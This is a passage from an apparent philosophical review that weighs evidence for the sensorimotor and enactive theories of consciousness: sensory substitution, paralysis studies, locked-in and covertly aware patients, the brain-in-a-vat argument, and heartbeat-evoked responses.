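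Block argued in 2003 that the experience is still touch, from which users have learned to work out where things are. One of the more telling results in his favor came in 2006, when Ron Kupers, Maurice Ptito and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the visual cortex of blind people trained on a tongue device. Some of them felt tingling on the tongue. If training had made the experience visual, one might have expected something more like a sight.

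Kiverstein and Farina take a middle position in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, arguing that all users have tactile sensations but that what skilled users perceive is not merely tactile. Hurley and Noë similarly say that adapted users may still feel the stimulation on their backs if they attend to it. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray proposed in 2012 that using such a device is more like reading, a new skill built on top of an existing sense. In a 2021 study of a device that turns images into sounds, Jacques Pesnot Lerousseau, Auvray and a colleague found that after training, pictures shown at the same time interfered with people's identification of the sounds. Participants' performance and their descriptions of the experience also depended on how good their hearing was. The skill seems to draw on both vision and hearing.

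The middle position fits these results best. Perceiving things at a distance is not enough to make an experience visual, because a blind person with a cane feels the kerb at the cane's tip, and nobody calls that seeing. Training gives users a new awareness of objects in space, as the theory predicts. No one has shown whether following some of the laws of sight also makes their experience feel somewhat like seeing.

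### Teaching people new laws

Another way to test the theory is to give people a law that no human sense normally follows. Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues at Osnabrück did this in 2005 with a belt of vibrators connected to a compass, so that the vibrator facing north buzzed. When the wearer turned, the buzz moved around the waist. Four people wore the belt for six weeks, and two reported a profound change, in which the buzzing gave way to a sense of where they were in relation to distant places.

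In 2016 the group published a longer study in which people trained with the belt for seven weeks. The participants said their perception of space had changed and they trusted their sense of direction more. Sleep recordings from early in the training showed changes typical of learning a physical skill. In a larger study published in 2023, Vincent Schmidt and colleagues trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks and compared them with a group who had neither belt nor training. All 53 participants then spent two and a half hours exploring a virtual town. Those with the belt pointed more accurately to north and to buildings they could not see.

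People can clearly learn the new law and use it. Whether they gain a new kind of experience is less certain, because the evidence is what belt-wearers say, and they know they are wearing an experimental sensory device. A person with a very good compass might also come to feel at home in a city without gaining a new sense.

Colour is a harder test, because it seems to have little to do with movement. In 2006, Aline Bompas and O'Regan had people look back and forth between a red patch on the left of a screen and a green patch on the right. After 40 minutes, the volunteers compared two yellowish patches. For the two to look the same, the left patch now had to be slightly redder and the right one slightly greener, as though the visual system had learned to discount the change that came with the eye movement. The effect did not appear when volunteers kept their eyes still during the training.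 A further experiment linked the effect to the eye movements rather than to positions on the screen.

The effect is small, and although it changes how people see a colour, it doesn't show that seeing colour consists in eye movements. A result with shapes also suggests that the movement may not always be needed for such a change. Arvid Herwig and colleagues had found that if an object at the edge of vision always becomes rounder or more angular as the eyes move towards it, people start to see such objects differently at the edge of vision. In 2018, Céline Paeye, Herwig and colleagues repeated this with volunteers who kept their eyes still while the object jumped to the centre of view. The volunteers' perception changed in the same way. In this case the visual system seems to have learned to associate an object's appearance at the edge with its appearance at the centre, whether the eyes or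 the object moved.

Virtual reality lets researchers change the laws directly. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki, Anil Seth and colleagues had people turn a virtual object by hand. The object was shown to one eye, while flashing patterns shown to the other kept it out of their experience, and the researchers measured how long it took to break through. Objects broke through sooner when the volunteer was controlling them live than when the computer replayed earlier movements. But objects that turned in the opposite direction to the hand broke through just as quickly as those that turned the right way. This is awkward for a theory built on knowledge of particular laws, because being in control made a difference but reversing the familiar law did not. Robinson and colleagues tried to isolate the same thing more recently in their experiment on looking towards a vanished face, described in the previous section.

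### When the same cortex goes with different experiences

In 2003, Hurley and Noë used the theory to make an argument about the brain. They collected cases in which a region of cortex receives signals from an unusual source, and asked whether the kind of experience a person has depends on the region or on the source.

Sometimes the experience matches the source of the input, and Hurley and Noë then say that the cortex "defers". People who went blind early in life use their visual cortex when reading Braille. When researchers applied magnetic pulses to that region, the blind readers made mistakes and felt missing or extra dots. The same pulses had no effect on touch in sighted people, so the visual cortex seems to contribute to touch in these readers. In another study, researchers rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the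 animals later used that part to respond to light as though they were seeing. Hurley and Noë grant that a sceptic can doubt what the ferrets experience, but they don't extend that doubt to the Braille readers, who can tell us what they feel.

In other cases the cortex "dominates", and an area that receives unusual input still produces the kind of experience it normally produces. Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm too. Hurley and Noë accepted the explanation that signals from the face had invaded the neighbouring area that used to serve the arm. In people with synaesthesia, hearing a word can activate a colour area, and they see a colour.

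Hurley and Noë propose that the cortex defers when the new signals change lawfully with what the person does and the person can explore those laws, and dominates when the new activity "dangles", unconnected to anything the person does. Braille readers, for example, feel the dots change as they move their fingers. In the tests on amputees, the experimenter did the stroking, so Hurley and Noë predict that amputees who stroked their own faces while watching in a mirror would stop feeling it in the missing arm. They think that two other rules, that the cortex defers when the new signals come from a different sense or when the change happens early in life, would not explain the cases even if they fitted them. They admit that they have no worked-out explanation of synaesthesia.

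Kiverstein and Farina call this the variable neural correlates argument and add a case from sensory substitution. Ptito and Kupers trained early-blind volunteers and a control group to use pulses on the tongue to tell which way a letter T was pointing. Brain scans then showed activity across large parts of the visual cortex in the blind volunteers but none in the controls.

Some of the brain science behind the argument has since been challenged. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued that brain regions do not take on new jobs after injury or blindness, and that apparent takeovers are the strengthening of existing connections and abilities. Makin and other colleagues then followed three people from before an arm amputation until well after it. In 2025 they reported that the brain's map of the hand had hardly changed and that signals from the lips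 had not moved into it. If that holds generally, the phantom arm is not a case of rerouting, and Hurley and Noë lose one of their main examples of dominance. Other evidence suggests that visual cortex can respond to senses other than sight. Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and a colleague trained 12 blind and 14 sighted adults for ten weeks to find objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Across the two groups combined, the primary visual cortex responded more to echoes after the training than before.

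The Braille findings survive Makin and Krakauer's criticism, though they may not be examples of rewiring. They show that a brain region is not tied to one kind of experience. Hurley and Noë acknowledge that the findings do not show that experience depends on anything outside the brain. Activity in the same region can differ in its neural properties, so every difference in experience could still correspond to a difference in the brain.

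### Does movement only train the brain?

Defenders of the brain-based view can accept nearly all of this evidence. Clark, drawing on Block's 2005 review, argues that the evidence shows only what it takes to train the brain. Moving the camera may set the strengths of connections between neurons, and once they are set, activity in those neurons may be enough for the experience. Prinz (2006) objected to seven lines of evidence in Noë's book and likewise concluded that the relation between vision and action is causal, not constitutive. Noë, who rejects this view, illustrates it with a boxer who needs years of training to throw a good left hook, although how hard the punch lands does not depend on how the boxer learned it.

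The objection applies especially well to an experiment that Noë cites as support. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed two kittens to opposite ends of a carousel. One walked, and its walking carried the other around in the air, so both saw much the same things move past. Only the kitten that walked developed normal depth perception. Noë's explanation is that an animal has to move itself to learn the laws, but this leaves open whether a cat that has learned them still needs its legs to see depth.

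Hurley's reply relies on her distinction between what fixes an experience and what explains it. Brain activity may be enough to fix the experience of an object looming closer, but that leaves open why the activity goes with looming rather than with some other experience. A trained user of a tactile device and a sighted person may both experience looming while using different brain regions, so describing their brains might not reveal what they have in common. They share a pattern running through brain, body and surroundings, in which approaching a thing makes its image grow. On this view, an explanation limited to the brain leaves out the pattern that explains why the experience is one of looming. In *Varieties of Externalism*, Hurley (2010) asks why patterns of activity inside the skull should be able to explain the qualities of experience while patterns that cross it are ruled out in advance.

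Clark grants that this avoids the training objection, but he thinks it gives up the claim at issue. Many philosophers who place the mind in the head already classify brain states by what they represent, and so by their relations to things outside. Two clocks with completely different works can both keep time with the Earth's rotation. Explaining why their hands move at the rate they do requires mentioning the Earth, even though each clock's works are inside its case. Similarly, an explanation of the mind can refer to the outside world even if the mind's machinery is all in the head.

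Hurley and Noë also claim that their explanation satisfies in a way that neural correlates do not. Someone who is told that a certain brain area goes with seeing can still ask why it does. Hurley and Noë think this question loses its force once the person is told that seeing is whatever obeys the laws of eye movements, blinks and expanding images. Clark answers that a good account of the brain could be satisfying too, since it could explain why people report looming and duck when a ball comes at them. He argues that neither account explains why seeing has the specific quality it has, and adds that Hurley and Noë concede this about their own. A physicist blind from birth could learn every law in the table above and still not know what it is like to see. Hurley and Noë can reply that the physicist lacks the practical knowledge, which is true, but then learning about the laws is not what makes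 seeing intelligible.

Kiverstein and Farina accept Clark's criticisms and argue from his own views instead. Clark holds that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, and he has described the trained user of a substitution device as an extended agent facing the wider world. They think he should accept that the user's conscious mind extends too. But he confines the notebook argument to unconscious states such as stored beliefs. The device could also become part of the person without becoming part of the physical basis of experience. Eyes are part of a person, for example, but a defender of the brain-based view counts them only as causes of seeing.

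So the sensorimotor theory plausibly explains some of the differences between kinds of experience, but this evidence gives little reason to think that the machinery of experience lies outside the head. Its defenders also have to resolve an ambiguity Clark noticed, which is whether seeing requires only know-how or also present movement. If it requires only know-how, the brain is the obvious place to store it, and the training objection stands. If the body has to be moving at the time, then what people experience while paralysed or dreaming could show that the theory is wrong.

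## Does experience continue when a person cannot act?

Most people have vivid experiences every night while lying almost still. Drugs and brain injuries can stop movement far more completely, and some people have described the experience or answered questions during it. If experience consists in present movement, it should stop or change in these cases. But people who cannot move may still have working senses, a body that regulates itself and a lifetime of past action, so how much each case shows depends on what remains.

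### Dreaming

In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the brainstem blocks signals to most muscles. The eyes still move rapidly and the diaphragm keeps the sleeper breathing. Little of what reaches the senses enters the dream.

Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can signal with eye movements agreed beforehand, which is evidence that people don't simply invent their dreams on waking. In 2021, Karen Konkoly, Ken Paller and colleagues reported asking lucid dreamers questions, including simple sums. During REM sleep, the dreamers answered 29 of the 158 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly, and most of the rest got no response.

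An enactive theorist might reply that dreamers still move their eyes. In 2018, Stephen LaBerge and colleagues found that when lucid dreamers watched their dreamed thumb move, their eyes followed it smoothly, as they would follow a real thumb. People who only imagine a moving thumb follow it in jerks. But the dreamers' eyelids were closed, so they could not explore their surroundings by moving their eyes to change the light reaching them, as people do when they look around a room.

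Noë replies that dream experience may not be the same kind of experience as waking perception, because it is less stable. LaBerge had noticed that writing in a dream usually changes if the dreamer looks away and back again. A real page stays the same, and Noë thinks waking experience is steady partly because the world is there to return to. That is plausible, but a defender of the brain-based view can accept it too, since a real page keeps producing the same signals in the brain. The dreamer also still sees a line of print, even if it changes two seconds later.

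Clark disagrees with the enactive theorists but offers them a better defence. Some experiences do not involve the auditory cortex, but it would be silly to conclude that none do. Likewise, dreams refute only the claim that all experience requires present action.

Dreamers might also be drawing on what they have done while awake. In 2011, Marie-Thérèse Saurat, Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues collected six weeks of dream reports from 15 paraplegic people, five of whom had been paraplegic from birth. All five reported moving their legs voluntarily in dreams, and the whole group dreamed of walking roughly as often as people who could walk. So people can dream of an action they have never performed. But those five had moved their arms and watched other people walk, so the study doesn't show that someone who had never acted could dream.

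### Awake under curare

Curare and similar drugs stop nerves from activating muscles. When surgeons began using them in the 1940s, doctors did not know whether they also dulled the mind. The anaesthetist Scott Smith tested this on himself. According to the Curious Clinicians podcast episode *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, colleagues gave him purified curare on 10 January 1946 while recording his brain activity. He received about two and a half times the dose that stops breathing, so they ventilated him. Afterwards he described what had happened around him, and in 1947 the team reported that the drug had not affected his consciousness or memory.

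In *Visual experiences during paralysis* (2011), Whitham, Fitzgibbon and colleagues completely paralysed six volunteers and kept them awake on a ventilator. Electrode recordings showed that the muscles around their eyes were inactive. An investigator held their eyelids open with a soft probe, and all of them reported vision that seemed normal except one, whose contact lenses had slipped. One volunteer also noticed some areas fading.

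The investigators then asked the volunteers to look at faces to their left and right. The volunteers could not move their eyes, but four of them saw the face they were trying to look at as clearly as if they were looking straight at it. The clarity was probably an illusion, because when the investigators later held up a sentence, one volunteer who could see it properly made out only a few words in the middle. In darkness, four volunteers saw a stationary point of light move in the direction they were trying to look. Three could draw circles and triangles with it, though a signature was too difficult.

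Whitham and colleagues propose that when the brain tells the eyes to turn left, it also sends a copy of that command to the systems that work out where things are. If the eyes had turned, the image of the light would have slid across the retina. Because the image stayed still, the brain registered the light as having moved left too. They allow that O'Regan and Noë could explain the result without a copy, by saying that the person was using their skill at looking even though their eyes did not move.

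Either way, these volunteers are a bigger problem for the sensorimotor theory than dreamers are. They were awake, looking at real things, and could see without moving their eyes. The theory was meant to explain this kind of experience, so Clark's defence is much less help here. The four who saw clear faces are also a problem for Noë's idea that the detail in a scene is like information on a remote server, available to viewers because they could fetch it by moving their eyes. These volunteers could not have fetched anything that way. Noë could say that their expectation of finding detail was enough, but an expectation can exist entirely in the brain.

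An image that stays perfectly still on the retina fades within seconds, and slight movements of the volunteers' heads, the faces and the hand-held light probably prevented this. Seeing therefore requires the image to move on the retina, but the viewer doesn't have to cause the movement.

Some bodily feelings also survive paralysis. Paralysed people could tolerate holding their breath for a long time, which many researchers took as evidence that breathlessness comes from contracting the breathing muscles. But Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, found that rising carbon dioxide still produced breathlessness under total paralysis. The feeling does not need the muscles, though it may depend on how the body monitors its blood.

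### The isolated forearm

Completely paralysed people can describe their experience only afterwards, and memory might mislead them. The isolated forearm technique, which Michael Tunstall introduced in 1977, leaves one hand unparalysed so that patients can answer at the time. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the hand, which the patient can then squeeze in reply to a question.

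Awake volunteers have communicated by hand signals while the rest of the body was paralysed. George Topulos, Robert Lansing and Robert Banzett reported in 1993 that their volunteers worked through a branching questionnaire and noticed and corrected the experimenter's misunderstandings. The anaesthesia newsletter *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes a later experiment in which awake volunteers' brain recordings produced readings on one commercial monitor typical of anaesthetised patients.

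The technique also shows that some surgical patients who look unconscious are conscious. Robert Sanders and colleagues reported in 2017 that 12 of 260 patients responded to a command after doctors had put in a breathing tube. In a 2023 study of adults under 40, 37 of 338 responded. Far fewer patients, about 1 in 900, remember being awake, so a patient's not remembering anything is poor evidence that they experienced nothing.

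EEG measures are not yet a good substitute for asking people whether they are aware. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) recorded six volunteers while they were awake, awake but paralysed, and paralysed under deep sedation. They trained a program to distinguish ordinary wakefulness from sedation with paralysis, then tested it on the recordings of awake paralysis. Using a popular measure of the complexity of brain signals, the program classified every stretch of awake paralysis as unaware. Using the strength of the brain's alpha rhythm, it classified 93% correctly.

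Halder and colleagues explain the drop in complexity under paralysis by pointing out that scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from muscles. The complexity measure fell most at the electrodes nearest to large muscles, as one would expect if it had partly been measuring muscle activity. An enactive theorist might instead read the drop as a sign that paralysis reduces consciousness, but the muscle explanation is simpler.

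### Locked-in syndrome

Paralysis from drugs lasts minutes or hours, but locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, can paralyze a person for decades. Damage to the pathways that carry commands to the body leaves people unable to speak or move their limbs, but most can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and many can still feel their bodies. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a memoir by blinking one eye as an assistant recited the alphabet. In a survey of people with the syndrome published in 2011 by Marie-Aurélie Bruno, Steven Laureys and colleagues, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy.

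Blinking is still action, so the rarer people who have lost even that are a stricter test. In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer control his eyes. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his motor cortex, and he learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing the activity of cells there. He used the tone to choose about one letter a minute, and asked for soup and beer, among other things. The implant gave him a new way to act, so his messages do not directly show what his experience was like without one. But he had to understand the instructions and try to follow them before he could learn to use it, and it is hard to believe that his experience began only when he first controlled the tone.

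Enactive theorists disagree about what these cases mean for their approach. Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, think the sensorimotor approach handles them poorly, partly because it risks reducing the body's role to having once trained the brain. In their view, an embodied being is a self-maintaining living system that makes sense of its situation, and paralysis does not remove the forms of agency this involves.

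This answers the objection to enactive theory but creates a difficulty. Nearly everything a completely locked-in person does as an agent, such as deciding, hoping and trying to move, could happen in the brain. Kyselo and Di Paolo would say that the person is still a living body and not just a brain. That may be right, but their answer then depends on the living-body claim, because the person can no longer visibly act.

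### Patients who seem unconscious

Some patients with severe brain injuries open their eyes but do not respond to anyone. Until the mid-2000s, doctors had almost no way to tell whether such a patient was aware.

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a car accident. They asked her, in a scanner, to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her home. As the review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes, each task increased blood flow in particular brain regions, much as it did in healthy volunteers. Sceptics suggested that hearing the word "tennis" might set off the response automatically. Owen's team pointed out that the activity lasted for the full half-minute until they told her to rest. In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues found such responses in 5 of 54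 patients, one of whom used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centres tested 353 adults with commands such as imagining tennis or opening and closing a hand, using functional MRI, electrical recordings from the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed brain activity indicating that they were following them. Of the 112 who did follow commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) did so on the brain tests.

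The second result suggests that the tests, which require several minutes of concentration, miss many people. Even among healthy volunteers, the pass rate ranged from 70% to 100% across centres. The share of hidden responders ranged from 2% to 45% across the centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently, so one in four is not a reliable estimate for patients in general.

About half of the 60 patients Bodien and colleagues counted showed signs of awareness, such as following things with their eyes, although they did not follow commands. The 2026 paper *Can she hear me?* applies the figure of up to one in four to patients diagnosed with the vegetative state, but Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply a rate nearer one in five among patients diagnosed with coma or the vegetative state.

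Following a command is different from having an experience, and these patients could not describe any. In Scientific American's *How to Detect Consciousness in People, Animals and Maybe Even AI*, the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini considers the right response in the brain as good a sign of consciousness as squeezing a hand. That seems fair, since people who squeeze a doctor's hand are not describing their experience either. Someone who thinks complex processing can occur without experience could doubt both signs.

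If the patients are conscious, they have experiences without moving in response to anything. An enactive theorist could say that people use their bodily skills when they imagine playing tennis. Many of the patients had probably played a sport, and all had moved around a home. But when a motionless person imagines serving a ball, their use of that skill takes place in the brain.

### Experiences from an electrode

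Patients keep more of their ability to act during direct brain stimulation than in any of the other cases. They are usually awake and can talk and move while surgeons stimulate the brain, often to plan an operation for epilepsy. When the stimulation makes them see or hear something, the usual cause is missing, because nothing in their surroundings corresponds to it.

The best-known cases come from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who reported with Phanor Perot in 1963 that 40 of 520 patients heard music or voices, saw scenes or seemed to relive past events under stimulation of the temporal lobe. *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex* reports that stimulating the area whose loss had left L.M. unable to see movement made two patients see motion that was not there. One saw something like the jump between two lights that flash in turn, and the other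 saw a side-to-side motion. Together with L.M.'s case, this is good evidence that activity in the area helps produce the experience of motion and is necessary for it.

Brain stimulation is weaker evidence that the brain alone is sufficient. Most of Penfield's patients had no such experience, and *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* points out that a single magnetic pulse to the head reliably produces a strong response in the brain, usually without any particular change in experience. Whether stimulation changes what someone experiences seems to depend on the pattern of activity it sets off and on what the rest of the brain is doing. The patients also had living bodies and normal senses throughout. Clark argues, as he does about dreams, that making someone smell jasmine with an electrode does not show that smelling real jasmine involves only the brain.

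### Having a skill and using it

| Case | Present movement | Sensory input | Bodily regulation | Past life of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaming | Eyes, breathing, twitches | Mostly shut out | Kept | Kept |
| Drug-induced paralysis | None, or one hand | Kept, but the person cannot direct it | Kept, with a ventilator | Kept |
| Locked-in syndrome | Often only blinks and eye movements | Largely kept | Mostly kept, often with medical help | Kept |
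| Hidden command-following | None in response to commands | At least hearing | Mostly kept, often with medical help | Kept |
| Brain stimulation | Kept | Kept, but not the cause of the experience | Kept | Kept |

The fullest enactive reply is that paralysed volunteers still know how their sensory input would change if they moved. If that knowledge is enough for experience, people who remain conscious while unable to move are not evidence against the enactive theory.

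But curare acts where nerves meet muscles and does not affect the knowledge stored in the brain. If people keep all the relevant know-how when their muscles stop working, the muscles' activity is not part of it. A pianist's skill may lie partly in trained fingers, but the knowledge that matters for seeing is how the view would change if the eyes turned, which the brain presumably stores. So if having the skill is enough for experience, the theory no longer includes the claim that current action is part of it.

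Having the skill cannot be enough for experience. Someone under a deep general anaesthetic still knows how to look around a room, but may have no experience. O'Regan and Noë seem to recognise this, because they say that a person has to be using the know-how. But it is hard to say what counts as using it when nothing moves. In the best example, Whitham's volunteers tried to look to one side and what they saw changed, so in a real sense they were using the skill of looking. Yet this use consisted of a command that never moved their eyes and the effects of that command within the brain. If this is enough, a skill can be used without any bodily action.

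An enactive theorist could insist that using a skill in waking life includes movement, even if a reduced form of that use can occur without it. This position is consistent, and Clark's point about the auditory cortex can be used to defend it. But supporting it would require an experience that loses its character when movement stops, for a reason other than a change in the brain, and none of these cases provides one. Each new kind of experience that survives without movement, whether seeing a face, needing air or dreaming of a walk, also makes it less likely that the remaining kinds require movement.

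Experience in general therefore does not require present movement, and evidence from a handful of volunteers indicates that ordinary seeing does not either. Some experiences, such as feeling an object's shape by moving one's hands over it, may still include the movement, but the cases discussed here give no positive reason to think so. People may also need a history of action to have the experiences they do, which defenders of the brain-based view can accept. Hurley's claim that explaining an experience requires mentioning action could still be true as well.

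These cases don't count against the living-body claim, because everyone in them had a heartbeat, a blood supply and a brainstem that helped to regulate both. Some needed a ventilator to breathe, but none had a brain cut off from the rest of the body. Surgery can almost cut off one hemisphere in this way, and brain tissue grown in a dish has no body around it.

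## Could a brain be conscious without a living body?

The people in the paralysis and locked-in cases could not act, but their brains still helped to run a living body. Thompson and Cosmelli think this is what matters, because they see consciousness as something a whole organism does as part of keeping itself alive. On their view, the smallest system that can be conscious is an organism, not a brain.

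### Three cycles

Thompson first put forward a version of this idea with Varela in 2001. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, quote their conjecture that there may be "no such thing as a minimal internal neural correlate" whose own properties are enough to produce experience. On this approach, the brain takes part in three cycles, in each of which influence runs both ways:

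- **Self-regulation.** The brain adjusts heartbeat, hormones and temperature, and the state of the body affects the brain in turn.
- **Sensorimotor coupling.** Moving changes what the senses pick up, which guides the next movement.
- **Interaction with others.** One person's gestures and expressions change another's, and the other's change theirs.

The cycle of self-regulation contributes to mood and the sense of being a self, and the cycle of sensorimotor coupling contributes to what perception is like.

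### Building the vat

Philosophers often illustrate the brain-based view with a thought experiment called the brain in a vat, in which surgeons remove someone's brain and keep it alive in nutrient fluid while a computer stimulates its nerve endings just as the body did. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Thompson and Cosmelli quote, holds that such a brain could have exactly the same experience as someone reading his book. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Thompson and Cosmelli ask what engineers would have to build to make this work.

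Engineers would need to replace the skull with a container of fluid. They would have to refresh the fluid continually because it carries away the brain's waste.

The engineers would also need a blood supply that matches what each part of the brain is doing. When a group of neurons becomes more active, nearby vessels let in more blood in response to chemical signals from the neurons and the cells around them, so a steady pump would not be enough. The brain also helps set the level of sugar in the blood. It can make the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline and make the pancreas release less insulin, which leaves more glucose for the brain. The engineers would therefore need something to do the work of those glands, the heart and the lungs.

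Most of the brain's activity starts within the brain, not in response to input. The brain's needs at any moment depend on this activity, so Thompson and Cosmelli argue that the support system has to respond to the brain directly, without waiting for someone outside to assess those needs. The brain in turn has to keep the pump and the rest of the system within working limits. The brain and the support system would then regulate each other, as a brain and body do.

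To give the brain ordinary perceptual experience, the engineers would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerves as a real scene would, and update the pattern each time the brain sent a command to move the eyes. Dennett thought that no computer could calculate or store the right response to everything a brain might do. Each burst of stimulation would also change the brain's need for blood and sugar, so the stimulator would have to work in step with the support system. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best way to meet these demands, and probably the only way, is to give the brain artificial sense organs and limbs that it controls.

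The engineers would have ended up with something that keeps itself going, senses its surroundings and acts on them. Thompson and Cosmelli call this a surrogate body. It need not be flesh, but it has to be organised much like a living body. They offer this claim as a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, and they think defenders of the brain-based view have to provide that evidence.

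### Needing a body and being partly made of one

The argument about input is the weakest step. A flight simulator calculates each new view after the pilot moves the controls, so it does not have to store every possible view. A computer could in principle respond to a brain's commands in the same way, giving the brain a virtual body without a physical one. Dreamers also have experiences with very little outside input, so matching the input may matter only for ordinary waking perception. Thompson and Cosmelli partly concede this, since they think it is an open question whether a brain with cruder input would have some kind of consciousness.

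Researchers have partly tested the claim that the brain must control its own support system. In 1963, Robert White and colleagues reported that they had removed monkeys' brains, supplied them with blood from outside, and still recorded electrical activity in the cortex. In 2023, Juan Pascual and colleagues described a computer-controlled pump that took over the blood supply to the brains of anaesthetised pigs. The brains' electrical activity changed little over five hours. The pigs were unconscious and their brains were still in their heads, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about experience. But a program set the pressure and flow, which suggests that outside control can work better than Thompson and Cosmelli expected, at least for a few hours.

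Even if their argument is right that a brain cannot work without something very like a body, defenders of the brain-based view can use Block's distinction between causing an experience and constituting it. They can reply that the same reasoning would wrongly make a computer's fan part of its calculating. The processor's activity produces heat, the heat determines how fast the fan has to spin, and the processor can control the fan's speed. The two regulate each other, and the processor overheats and shuts down without the fan, yet nobody thinks the fan does part of the calculating. Block makes the same point with the example of blood flow.

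Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody knows how to draw this line in the biology of consciousness. Which cause seems most important depends on what an investigator wants to explain, and in a system where everything affects everything else, it may be impossible to separate one part's contribution from the state of the whole. This is a fair answer to the fan example. That example is convincing because engineers understand calculation and can trace each step of it inside the processor, which nobody can do for experience.

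But if nobody can draw the line between what constitutes consciousness and what only enables it, nobody can say that the body is on the constitutive side. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that if the brain processes crucial for consciousness could not occur without a body, this would be a reason to count the body as a constituent. This does not follow, because a computer's processor cannot keep calculating without a fan to cool it, yet the fan is not part of the calculation.

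Thompson and Cosmelli take a better argument from Hurley. The vat story is supposed to hold the brain constant while removing the body, so it must be possible to unplug the brain from its body and plug it into something else. If everything that could replace the body is itself a body, the story never describes a brain that has experiences without one, and so it doesn't support the brain-based view. They accept that brain states might still determine experience, so their conclusion concerns only what neurons alone can *explain*.

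They also ask what the surgeons are supposed to put in the vat. Besides neurons, the brain contains glial cells, which many researchers think are important for learning, and immune cells that influence mood and pain. Block can easily include the glial cells because they are inside the skull. Immune and hormonal signals are harder for him to deal with because they constantly pass between the brain and the rest of the body.

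Block also describes a thought experiment much like Clark's freak accident, in which a brain comes into existence by chance, in the right state, with no body. Thompson and Cosmelli see no reason to think it would have any experience. They compare it to a stomach that goes through its usual motions outside a body, which they say is not digesting. But digesting is something a stomach does to food, so a stomach without food cannot digest. The comparison assumes that experience also requires something outside the brain, which is the question in dispute.

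### Heartbeats and perception

If self-regulation is part of the mechanism of consciousness, signals from the organs should affect what people consciously perceive. Much of the research on this uses the heartbeat-evoked response, the brain activity that follows each heartbeat. Researchers measure it by averaging scalp recordings over many beats.

Tallon-Baudry, Campana and colleagues (2018), in *The neural monitoring of visceral inputs, rather than attention*, describe an experiment that members of the group published in 2014. Seventeen people looked for a striped pattern so faint that they saw it on only some trials. Just before the pattern appeared, the brain's response to the heartbeat was larger when they went on to see it. People saw the pattern 5 to 10 percentage points more often when this response was larger, about the same improvement the group had found in other experiments when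 people directed their attention to the right place. People reported a pattern on only 2.6% of the trials without one.

The group also found that these responses vary with how much a person's passing thoughts are about themselves. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues propose that the heart and gut act as clocks that constantly send signals to the brain, and that monitoring these signals gives the brain a point of reference for the "I" in "I have seen the stimulus". They chose the internal organs partly because locked-in patients are conscious without any feedback from movement.

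In the 2014 experiment, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing did not differ between trials where people saw the pattern and trials where they missed it. Only the brain's response to the heartbeat differed. A defender of the brain-based view can therefore treat the result as another case of brain activity that accompanies experience. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Cutting off the heart's signals would be a stronger test, but they reach the brain by several routes, and the nerves that carry them also carry commands back to the organs.

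A larger experiment found the opposite relationship. Al, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Heart–brain interactions shape somatosensory perception and evoked potentials*, gave 37 people weak electrical pulses to a finger, of which they detected about half. The brain's response to the heartbeat was larger before pulses that people missed than before pulses they detected. After a larger response, people were less willing to say that they had felt a pulse, but no better or worse at telling whether there had been one. In the vision experiment, people were better at telling whether a pattern was there after a larger response.

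Al and colleagues suggest that the response is larger when people's attention has turned inwards, towards the body. Tallon-Baudry and colleagues had rejected that explanation for vision because it predicted that people would miss more patterns when the response was larger. With touch, people did miss more when the response was larger. Perhaps the two senses differ, but a general theory of the "I" in experience should not require the signal to help people see and hinder them from feeling touch.

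The timing of the heartbeat also has a small effect on detection. Al and colleagues' participants detected 52.4% of pulses that came while the heart was relaxing and 49.5% of those that came while it was contracting. The vision experiment found no such effect. In *Cardiac Signals Facilitate the Breakthrough to Awareness of Emotional Stimuli*, Ozturk, McFadyen and Azevedo report that signals from the heart helped emotional images reach awareness, though people did not necessarily get better at telling the images apart. A 2026 preprint, *Brain-body timing gates conscious access across sensory systems*, extends the idea to breathing. In hearing, touch and vision, bursts of activity towards the front of the brain came before people detected a faint stimulus. The bursts lined up with particular phases of the heartbeat and breath, and how well they lined up predicted whether people noticed the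 stimulus.

There are reasons to treat all this with caution. Steinfath, Azanova and colleagues (2026), in *Heartbeat‐Evoked Responses in M/EEG*, reviewed 132 studies and found that fewer than a third had enough participants to reliably detect effects of the usual size. For some important steps in the analysis, researchers in up to 80% of studies did not report what they had done. Sensors on the head also pick up the heart's own electrical field. Averaging usually removes interference, but it cannot remove this field, because the field comes with every beat.

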